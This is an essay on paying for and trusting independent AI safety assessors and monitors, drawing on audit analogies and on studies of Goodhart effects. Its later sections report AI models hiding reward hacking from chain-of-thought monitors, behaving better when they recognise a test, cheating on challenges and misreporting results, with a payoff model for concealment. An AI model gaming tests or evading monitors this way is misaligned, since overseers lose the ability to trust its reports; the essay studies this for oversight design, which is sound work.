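A drug company pays for its own trials, but a regulator judges the results. An AI developer can usually publish an assessor's opinion without anyone reviewing it, so readers may never find out if the developer's money influenced it. Without such a review, the fourth of the five conditions, that a vendor can report bad news and stay in business, is hard to meet.

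The developer chooses the assessor and has no duty to choose a strict one. It then sets the scope of the assessment. Desai describes an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favorable report, which customers might mistake for a broader endorsement. The developer also controls what the assessor can see during the work and decides afterward whether to hire the assessor again. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that nobody forces AI companies to work with outside experts and that they "kind of write their own rules."

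Suppose an assessor makes a profit of $600,000 a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. If a critical report in the first year would end the contract, publishing it would cost the assessor four years of profit, or $2.4 million. Even if the developer makes no threats, the assessor can protect the contract without lying, by treating a borderline result as a pass or leaving an awkward question for next year.

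### Ratings shopping

A company can get an overly favorable opinion even if every assessor is honest. Suppose a model is too dangerous to release, but each competent assessor has a 20% chance of mistakenly clearing it. A company that asks one assessor has a 20% chance of a favorable opinion. If it asks five and publishes only the most favorable opinion, the chance rises to 67%, assuming their mistakes are unrelated. Readers of the published report don't know about the other four assessments.

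This practice is called ratings shopping, after the agencies that rate the safety of bonds. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks selling mortgage securities could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and then hire the most generous. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed that shopping becomes more worthwhile as products become more complex, because honest raters disagree more. If each assessor in the example above had only a 5% chance of wrongly clearing the model, the chance that at least one of five would do so would be just 23%.

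Frontier AI is among the more complex products to assess. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Competent assessors can therefore easily reach different conclusions, and a developer can choose among them. This would be harder if the developer had to publish the name of every assessor it had approached.

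### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects assessors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain polluting factories had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The regulator licensed the auditors and didn't let them audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

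Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system on 473 factories over two years in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly chose about half of the factories for the new system and left the rest under the old one. They assigned auditors to the factories in the new system at random, and the auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements to check them. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

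Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, while the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met a pollution standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement wasn't only due to better auditors.

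Factories in the new system also cut their pollution by a modest amount, about 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which presumably expected the regulator to act once it had accurate figures.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed. It does show that licensing and rotation were not enough by themselves, because the old system had both. Assessors of AI would also be harder to check. In Gujarat, an engineer could measure the same chimney again. A second team can repeat an AI test, but the test may be a poor guide to the risk. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

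### Competition among vehicle testers

Competition usually helps customers, but a company paying for its own assessment may want a lenient test. Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel studied 28 million vehicle-emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State for *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). Car owners choose the garage and want to pass, and a dirty exhaust mostly harms other people.

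Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed, which helps explain the leniency. Unlike the Gujarat team, which assigned auditors at random, the researchers didn't randomize competitors, so other differences between neighborhoods could explain part of the pattern. But the loss of customers after a failed test is hard to explain any other way.

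A larger supply of AI assessors could therefore make assessments worse if developers choose among them. Fathom, an advocacy group, has proposed a marketplace of independent verification organizations and expects companies that follow best practices to gain a commercial advantage. Each state would run its own process and recognize the outcomes and standards of the others. If developers could pick any recognized verifier, verifiers in one lenient state could end up assessing developers from across the country.

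### Enron and Boeing

In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron went bankrupt the following year.

The $52 million was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had little reason to risk its reputation for Enron. But Enron was a very important client for Andersen's Houston office and the partner in charge of the account, so the people doing the audit were not financially independent of Enron even though the firm was. When Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods, Andersen took him off its Enron work after Enron complained.

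Assessors employed by the company they assess can feel pressured, as some at Boeing did. The US Federal Aviation Administration doesn't have enough staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's own engineers to act on its behalf. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 on an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the authorized engineers who responded, 39% perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

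The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017, after delegating part of the work to Boeing employees. Two of the aircraft later crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people, after software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. Delegation was not the only cause, because Boeing also kept important information from the FAA. Congress kept the delegation system but gave the FAA more control over which employees do this work and introduced penalties for pressuring them. The internal safety teams that AI developers have promised the White House have no comparable protection.

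### Other ways to pay

Developers could pay AI assessors directly, but there are at least four alternatives:

| Arrangement | Who usually chooses the assessor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer pays | The developer | A critical report can cost the assessor its next contract |
| Donors pay | The assessor offers its services and the developer accepts or refuses | The developer can still refuse access, and donations can dry up |
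| An insurer pays | The insurer | The insurer cares only about losses it covers |
| An industry levy pays | Whoever runs the fund | Developers may influence the fund as a group |
| A central body assigns assessors, whoever pays | The central body | It needs legal power or the developers' agreement, and enough qualified assessors |

Donors have no contract to lose, but many who fund AI safety work think the danger is serious, so a skeptic might expect the evaluators they support to exaggerate it. Donations can also be large. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026. At the $3 million a year assumed earlier for a team of six embedded specialists, that would pay for one team at each of six developers for almost four years.

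Insurers have long inspected what they insure, as Hartford Steam Boiler has done since 1866. The insurer loses money if its inspector passes a boiler that later explodes, so it has a reason to pay for accurate inspections. This incentive works for ordinary accidents but is weaker for AI catastrophes, which an insurer would probably exclude or cover only up to a limit.

A levy would stop a developer from punishing one assessor by withholding its fee, but it could still fail if developers could choose between rival funds. American bank supervision had a similar problem. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency is funded by fees from the banks it supervises, and a bank can't replace an examiner it dislikes. But before the financial crisis, some lenders could switch to a different supervisor. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was also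 funded by fees and had a reputation for leniency. Congress later abolished that office.

Central assignment is the most direct way to stop companies from choosing their own assessors, and Gujarat is good evidence for it. The state's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015. But Gujarat had many auditors who could measure a factory's emissions, while only a few organizations can assess a frontier model. A new team might also spend months learning how a developer works, so a central body could assign each team for three years and let the developer reject one candidate on security grounds. It would also need to recheck the assessors' work, because assessors with guaranteed work have less reason to do it well.

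### What three evaluators accept

METR refuses money from AI companies and from frontier developers' employees. Its donors include foundations and the UK AI Security Institute. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote earlier that it was open to donations from AI lab employees, excluding senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half of its funding. Barnes gave this as an example of METR's conflicting incentives.

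Transluce likewise takes no fee for its pilot at OpenAI, while Desai's firm, Schellman, sells its assessments to the companies that want them. OpenAI says it offers to pay all its outside assessors and never makes payment depend on the results. Under those terms, a favorable result doesn't affect the assessor's fee, but the assessor may still hope it will lead to another contract.

Developers have also begun to set standards for independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting firm. Accenture's annual revenue is about $70 billion, so it could hardly depend on Anthropic financially. But it also sells services built on Anthropic's models, and in December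 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group. The Enron case suggests that Accenture's independence also depends on whether the people doing the assessment would suffer if that relationship ended.

### METR's criticism of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a useful test of whether an assessor can publish criticism. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that this was probably true. But they attributed it mainly to the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

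They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Only someone with confidential access could have told readers that the private version's additional examples made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and while Anthropic was checking the review, METR made minor changes in response to feedback but didn't change any conclusions. This is evidence that METR can publish criticism and that Anthropic will let it. But readers wouldn't necessarily know if a developer had vetoed a different review.

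In May, METR (2026) had also criticized an earlier Anthropic report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR said the argument relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence, partly because the sample was too small, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no." It accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that reflected the changes it expected Anthropic to make, so readers could compare the two.

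In November, METR published findings from a much deeper look at the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's accompanying study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

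METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. These rights are valuable, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment on the points where they would most like to check it. This may often happen when assessors get deeper access.

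METR's independence is also disputed. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no, pointing out that some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that METR works from a shared research center that hosts some of them, both of which METR itself discloses. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. METR's reviews are some evidence that these ties haven't silenced it, though they can't show what METR might have written without the ties.

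Gyges's objection about authority is harder to answer. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, while Anthropic can end METR's access. In all three reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk was low. A finding that Anthropic should delay a valuable model would be a much harder test of independence, and a for-profit assessor that depended on Anthropic's fees would have more to lose than METR from publishing it.

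Donor funding doesn't remove the pressure either. In the exercise with four developers, METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between them on safety or capabilities. An insurer choosing which developer to cover would have found such comparisons very useful.

### Who may call themselves an auditor?

Desai points out that the White House accord doesn't define "assessor" or "independence" or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. Patrick Sullivan, a vice president at A-LIGN, similarly argues in Federal News Network that the accord needs rules for auditors. Schellman and A-LIGN both sell assessments. A-LIGN's staff profile page, *Patrick Sullivan*, lists SOC 2 and ISO 42001 audits and penetration tests among the firm's services. Strict entry rules would probably bring such firms business and keep out some competitors.

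The complaint is still correct. *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026), from the trade publication Human Resources Director, which doesn't sell audits, also notes that the accord names no auditors. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

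Some of Desai's remedies would cost little. Assessors would disclose their business relationships with a developer before starting work and state in their reports what they had left out. Desai also says a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the firm helped design the controls it is assessing. A ban on assessing one's own work would be clearer, but it would exclude some of the people who know those controls best.

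A law can run into the same problem. Bramwell (2026) notes in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that an Illinois statute requires an audit by a profession that does not yet exist. Until someone defines that profession, developers will have a lot of freedom to decide who qualifies as an auditor.

### Assurance levels and an auditor of auditors

The four levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs), would tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

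| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice; their recommended baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Their near-term goal for the leading developers |
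| AAL-3 | A fuller picture of the company's systems, processes and risks, taking fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer shows an auditor its monitoring policy and some test results. At AAL-1, the auditor might check whether the tests support the developer's claims about one model. At AAL-2, it might also interview staff and examine internal records to learn whether the developer follows the policy. To reach AAL-4, it would have to rule out that the developer was hiding a second, unmonitored system.

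The levels would make it harder for a developer to present a narrow audit as a broad one. But they measure the strength of the evidence and don't address who should pay, so an auditor with excellent access could still soften its conclusions to keep a client. Brundage and colleagues therefore also recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, and they call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they assess.

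Brundage and colleagues model their "auditor of auditors" on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The AI version would be a nonprofit, and the government would have final approval of its standards. They think this would combine public authority with the speed of a private organization.

The argument for such a body is strong because readers can't repeat a confidential audit, but an inspector with the auditor's access could. The inspector could reread the evidence from a sample of finished audits and judge whether the conclusions were too lenient. It would also see patterns across clients, such as an auditor that had never failed anyone. Some of the paper's authors work for organizations that might be accredited under such a scheme or benefit from it, including Apollo Research, METR,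 UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company. They have relevant experience and an interest in the outcome.

### Can company payment work?

Many established assessors charge the companies they assess. Manufacturers pay UL Solutions to test electrical products, and its inspectors visit their factories unannounced to check that later products match the ones it tested. Listed companies also pay their financial auditors. After Enron, Congress kept that arrangement but changed the conditions. Independent directors now hire the auditor, the lead partner has to rotate off after five years, and auditors can't sell most kinds of consulting to companies they audit.

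Some evidence suggests that inspections by the accounting oversight board help. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, including auditors in countries that didn't let the board inspect them. Auditors who were open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, although clients paid the auditors in both groups. The board's staff still estimated that about 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 had serious deficiencies. They select many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

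The threat of losing accreditation is a stronger deterrent for assessors with many clients. Suppose the assessor that would lose $2.4 million by publishing a critical report has ten equally profitable clients. If an inspector caught it softening the report, it would lose its accreditation and therefore all ten clients, worth $24 million. A more than 10% chance of being caught should therefore deter it. An assessor with only one client would lose that client anyway by being honest, so the threat gives it no further reason to be honest.

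Liability could deter that assessor if the damages exceeded the value of the contract. Investors can sue a financial auditor who misleads them, but someone harmed by an AI model usually has no contract with the evaluator and might struggle to show that a careful report would have prevented the harm. Too much liability would also drive away good evaluators. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices.

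An accreditor could also limit how much of an assessor's income comes from one client. Under the international ethics code for accountants, a firm must stop auditing a listed company that has provided more than 15% of its fees for five years in a row. An AI assessor that earned all its income in equal shares from the six signatories of the White House accord would get almost 17% from each, which is above that limit. To comply, it would need other customers, such as governments, insurers or deployers. Most specialists in frontier models lack such customers, unlike large accounting firms.

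## When passing the test replaces reducing the risk

Even an honest, independent assessor can report a misleading result if the company has built its product to do well on the assessor's test. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, described a similar problem in 1975. The Bank had found a fairly stable relationship between interest rates and the amount of money in the economy, but the relationship broke down once officials relied on it to control the money supply. People now usually quote Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's words: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her wording is a little too strong, since a measure can get worse without becoming useless.

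### Paying for the measurable part of a job

In a multitask model published in 1991 by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, a customer pays someone to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. If the tasks compete for the same time, a bonus for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others and can do more harm than good. For example, a teacher who is paid more when test scores rise may spend less time on anything the test doesn't measure.

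With two tasks, of which the customer can measure only the first, the best bonus per unit of measured work is:

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the customer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task gets harder as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much harder one task gets as the worker does more of the other. r is how much the worker dislikes risk, and σ² is the amount of random error in the measurement.

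Suppose luck plays no part, and B₁, B₂, C₁₁ and C₂₂ all equal 1. If the tasks don't compete (C₁₂ = 0), the best bonus is 1, the full value of the work. If they compete strongly (C₁₂ = 0.8), it falls to 0.2. If they compete that strongly and the unmeasured task is worth 25% more than the measured one, the best bonus is zero. In the model, people do some of the unmeasured work anyway, perhaps out of professional pride, and a large bonus for the measured task would make them stop.

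A vendor that sells AI monitoring has to catch the failures in its customers' tests and look for failures nobody has thought of, and the second task is much harder to measure. Suppose the standard test suite covers 40 known types of failure and misses 60 others. The last two rows of the table assume that half of real failures are of known types, that the types within each group are equally common, and that all failures cost the same. The illustrative deployer from earlier sections expects to lose $800,000 a year without a monitor.

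| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Known types caught | 38 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Other types caught | 3 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
| Test score | 95% | 75% |
| Real failures stopped | 50% | 62.5% |
| Yearly losses prevented | $400,000 | $500,000 |

A deployer that chooses by test score buys A and gives up $100,000 of protection a year. The vendor of B could win the sale by moving its engineers from searching for new failures to working on the 40 known ones, which would make B similar to A.

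A is the better product if more than about 69% of real failures are of known types. But that share will probably fall as developers fix the failures they know about. If it fell to 30%, A would stop 32% of failures and B would stop 57.5%, but their test scores would not change.

### Hiring audits in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate. If a tool selects 50% of men and 38% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.76.

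American regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate, but the city's law sets no minimum. A high ratio doesn't show that a tool identifies suitable applicants, because software that picked applicants at random would also score close to 1.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted the required notice to applicants. Nobody can tell how many of the others broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer gives the tool's output enough weight, and employers judge that for themselves. As a result, two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit.

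Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had good reason not to publish them. As *Null Compliance* points out, the fine for a violation can't exceed $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case can cost much more.

The city's enforcement was weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes a New York State Comptroller review covering the two years to June 2025. The responsible city agency had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the agency. The agency has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, which include interviewing employers and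 asking for demonstrations of their tools.

The law did create work for auditors, and vendors fitted their products to it. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes how Eticas.ai, an auditing company, adapted its own broader method for detecting bias into software for the law's minimum tests. The paper also criticizes the law's limits, including which groups it covers and how it measures bias. But an employer that only wants to comply has little reason to pay for the broader audit.

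Some employers avoided the tools even without enforcement, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). It is unclear whether this helped applicants, because no law requires employers to audit the people who read applications instead. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't tell whether the city's law has reduced or increased discrimination.

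### Training a model to hide its shortcuts

An AI model can also adapt to a test, because training rewards whatever scores well. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can check that reasoning for signs of reward hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to this written reasoning as well.

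According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent during the run, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the behavior got worse. If the 26% rise reflects the true number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46.

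In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the suspicious words stayed about as frequent as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. Google didn't use the run for any production model, and the effect might be larger or smaller in a full-scale run. Dragan and Popa (2026) give it as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

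OpenAI had seen the same danger in 2025. Its paper *CoT Monitoring* found that a weaker model could catch a stronger one's reward hacking by reading its reasoning, often much better than by watching its actions alone. But when OpenAI trained a model hard against such a monitor, the model kept hacking and stopped revealing its intentions in its reasoning. Developers can also train against a model's reasoning by accident, as Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports. A vendor that sells a monitor for written reasoning therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model, and usually has to rely on the developer's own account.

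*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) uses a simple mathematical model to work out when penalties lead to concealment. An invented example follows the same logic. An AI model earns 10 points for appearing to finish a task and loses 10 if a monitor catches it cheating. The monitor catches 90% of open cheating but only 10% of concealed cheating, and concealment lowers the AI model's score by 1 point.

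| Strategy | Average points |
|---|---|
| Cheat openly | 1 |
| Cheat and conceal it | 8 |
| Work honestly on a task with a 90% chance of success | 9 |
| Work honestly on a task with a 30% chance of success | 3 |

Training would favor honest work on the easy task and concealed cheating on the hard one. On an impossible task, honest work gets no reward, so the monitor would have to catch more than 90% of concealed cheating to keep training from favoring it.

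Hochberg finds that rewarding a model for honestly reporting that it can't solve a task doesn't necessarily favor concealment. In the example, a model given 8.5 points for such a report would earn more than it would by cheating and concealing it. But the model might then give up on tasks it had an 80% chance of finishing, unless the developer could tell which tasks were really impossible.

### Models that recognize tests

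In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues used 1,000 prompts and transcripts from evaluations and ordinary use to test whether models can tell the two apart. Given one example of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the evaluation about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model that can do this might behave well only when it detects an evaluation. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal patterns that Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to use to recognize artificial situations, the model sometimes behaved worse.

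peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports a more direct experiment. peralice, a pseudonymous researcher, gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut, then repeated it with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With that sentence, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 7% of attempts instead of 34%. The older Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

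The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the result very tentative. The sentence may have just served as a hint to follow the rules. Still, a deployer that saw only the 7% would badly underestimate how often the model took the shortcut without that sentence. At first, peralice also mistook some of Fable 5.2's cheating for grading errors, because the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

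Cheating can also distort tests of ability. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking challenges. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% without cheating, so the raw score overstated their ability by more than half. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answers from files in the testing system. Strict warnings cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more after a warning. The study found these problems by checking each of the 1,518 attempts, which a buyer who gets only a final score can't do.

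### What safety benchmarks measure

A safety benchmark may mostly measure how capable a model is. In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues ran many models through ordinary capability tests, combined each model's results into one score, and compared that score with the model's results on safety benchmarks. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. But more capable models scored as less safe on a benchmark of knowledge useful for making weapons.

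A benchmark can still be useful when the correlation is high, since a model that makes fewer mistakes is safer in at least that respect. But a customer shouldn't pay a vendor for an improvement that would have come with the next model anyway. Suppose a vendor's monitor scored 65% last year and scores 80% this year, after the vendor updated its software and switched to a newer AI model. If last year's software scores 78% with the newer model, the vendor's own work accounts for only two of the 15 points. That comparison takes little work to run, and a customer could require it in the contract.

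Many benchmarks are also too imprecise to rank similar products. In 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only about 16% of the papers introducing them used statistical tests to compare results. If a monitor catches 75 of 100 test failures and its competitor catches 79, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### What checklists are good for

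A fixed list of tests sets a minimum standard for monitors. In the example with 40 known failure types, the standard suite would show that a monitor catching only ten was a poor product. Known failures can also be very common, especially among companies that have just started using AI agents.

Medicine has good evidence for checklists but also some reason for caution. In 2009, researchers reported that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% in eight hospitals that adopted a 19-item World Health Organization checklist. The Canadian province of Ontario later encouraged all its hospitals to use surgical checklists and made them report whether they did. Nearly all reported very high compliance, but deaths at 101 hospitals fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could have been chance. Some of the early benefit may have come from better teamwork or other changes made at the same time. Staff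 in Ontario may also have ticked boxes without doing the checks.

Fixed tests also let customers compare products. If 20 vendors each invent their own test, every vendor can come first on one. Without a common test, a hesitant customer may buy nothing. *Null Compliance* acknowledges that Local Law 144 gave auditors customers and a place to try out their methods, so later laws could build on that experience. The city could, for example, publish every audit in one place and decide for itself which tools the law covers.

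### Contracts that reward lower risk

Based on Holmström and Milgrom's model, a customer might tie less of a vendor's pay to any single score and divide the work between vendors. It could pay one vendor by results for catching known failures and another a fixed fee to search for new ones. The second vendor would have no bonus to draw it away from the search, though the customer would still have to judge whether it was trying.

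**Hidden and changing tests.** In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, introduced a test in which it crashes the driver's-side front corner of a car into a barrier. Carmakers strengthened that side. In 2016, the institute tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver's-side ratings, and only one did well enough for a good rating. The institute then began rating both sides, and carmakers improved the passenger side too.

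AI buyers could similarly replace some of their tests every few months. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures, protect them from gaming, and let findings expire when an important assumption behind them no longer holds. Suppose a new set of hidden tests costs $300,000. The deployer in the example gains only $100,000 a year from choosing B over A, so it wouldn't buy the tests alone, but ten deployers could split the cost at $30,000 each.

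Each use of a hidden test reveals more about it, and the test covers only failures that its designers could imagine. Models may also anticipate hidden tests. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that a model facing an impossible coding task reasoned about whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its answer, and whether they would catch it.

A customer could hold back part of the fee until a second assessor has repeated a random sample of the work. The Gujarat experiment included rechecks, and the New York Comptroller's review in effect rechecked the city's work. If a full audit costs $900,000, repeating a tenth of it might cost $90,000, plus the time the second team needs to learn the system. But two assessors who use the same method can miss the same things, so their agreement may be weak evidence that the work is sound.

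A second monitor can also show whether a model has learned to hide misbehavior from the first. Suppose a developer's monitor and an independent one each flag 10% of a model's attempts. The developer then trains the model against its own monitor, which afterward flags only 2%, while the independent monitor still flags 8%. The drop probably comes more from the model learning to avoid the first monitor than from better behavior. Hochberg proposes a test like this, although it depends on assumptions about each monitor's accuracy. The developer must also keep the second monitor out of training, which may be easier if an outside vendor controls it.

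Tools that read a model's internals need similar checks. Hochberg re-examined 266 published training runs and found that such tools can give reassuring results on the trained model even when something is wrong. Rescoring the same outputs with a fixed version of the internals revealed some of the missed problems, but finding the others required testing the model's behavior.

A deployer can plant harmful-looking actions among its agents' normal work and pay the monitoring vendor according to how many its monitor catches. If the monitor catches 45 of 50, its true catch rate for actions like these is probably between 78% and 97%. The deployer has to make the actions realistic without letting them do damage, and its security staff have to spend time on the extra alarms.

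The result depends heavily on what the deployer plants. If it plants only the 40 known types, A will beat B again. American airports regularly add images of weapons to X-ray scans to keep screeners alert, yet in 2015 undercover testers got fake weapons or explosives past them in 67 of 70 attempts, according to leaked results. An AI monitor might also learn to recognize planted actions, much as Volkswagen's software recognized emissions tests.

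Real failures are better evidence than staged ones, but a bonus for having fewer incidents rewards a vendor for overlooking them. If agents cause 40 incidents, a poor monitor that notices ten produces a better-looking record than a good one that notices 30. A better contract would reward the vendor for the share of known incidents that its monitor found before a customer or a later review did. Staff would have to spend time investigating the incidents the monitor missed, and the share would still leave out any that no one discovered.

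It also helps if people can report incidents to someone who can't punish them. Since 1976, American pilots have sent confidential safety reports to NASA, not only to the aviation regulator. Hochberg wants AI developers to tell an independent body about incidents, the fixes they applied and independent checks of those fixes. Developers would bear the cost of reporting and would probably worry about lawsuits and leaks.

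A vendor can offer a warranty that pays part of the loss if its product fails. Suppose it charges the illustrative deployer $400,000 a year and promises $10 million if the $20 million accident happens. A good monitor cuts the annual chance of that accident from 4% to 2%, so the warranty costs its vendor an average of $200,000 a year. If the monitor does nothing, the average cost is $400,000, which is the vendor's entire fee. A vendor that knew its product was useless would therefore have no reason to offer the warranty. A $1 million warranty would deter few such vendors, because it would cost them only $40,000 a year on average.

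A startup with $35 million could pay only three $10 million claims. If it had sold the warranty to 1,000 deployers whose agents all ran on the same faulty model, it could owe $10 billion. An insurer could back the warranty but would probably cap the payout. The startup might also dispute a claim by arguing that the deployer had ignored an alarm or given its agents work that the contract didn't allow.

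### Why none of this measures a rare catastrophe

Each of these contracts depends on counting failures. Six developers that each had a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a disaster would very probably go ten years without one, whether or not a product halved that chance. A warranty doesn't help either, because no vendor could pay for a $1 trillion accident.

Hidden tests and planted failures can produce plenty of data, but only about staged events. To estimate the probability of a disaster from those data, an evaluator would also need to know how often the model would try the same things in real use. The tests may not show this, because a model capable of causing a disaster may be especially good at recognizing a simulation.

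Engineers often estimate the risk of a rare accident by testing each safeguard separately and combining the results. Suppose a developer has a monitor, a second monitor and a team that reviews suspicious activity, and each misses 10% of staged attacks. One attack in 1,000 gets past all three if their misses are unrelated, but one in ten does if they all miss the same attacks. The developer can't find out which is true by testing the safeguards separately. It could test them together, but it would need several thousand varied attacks to measure a rate near one in 1,000, and a capable model might still find an attack that nobody had staged.

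## Does what today's customers buy help against severe risks?

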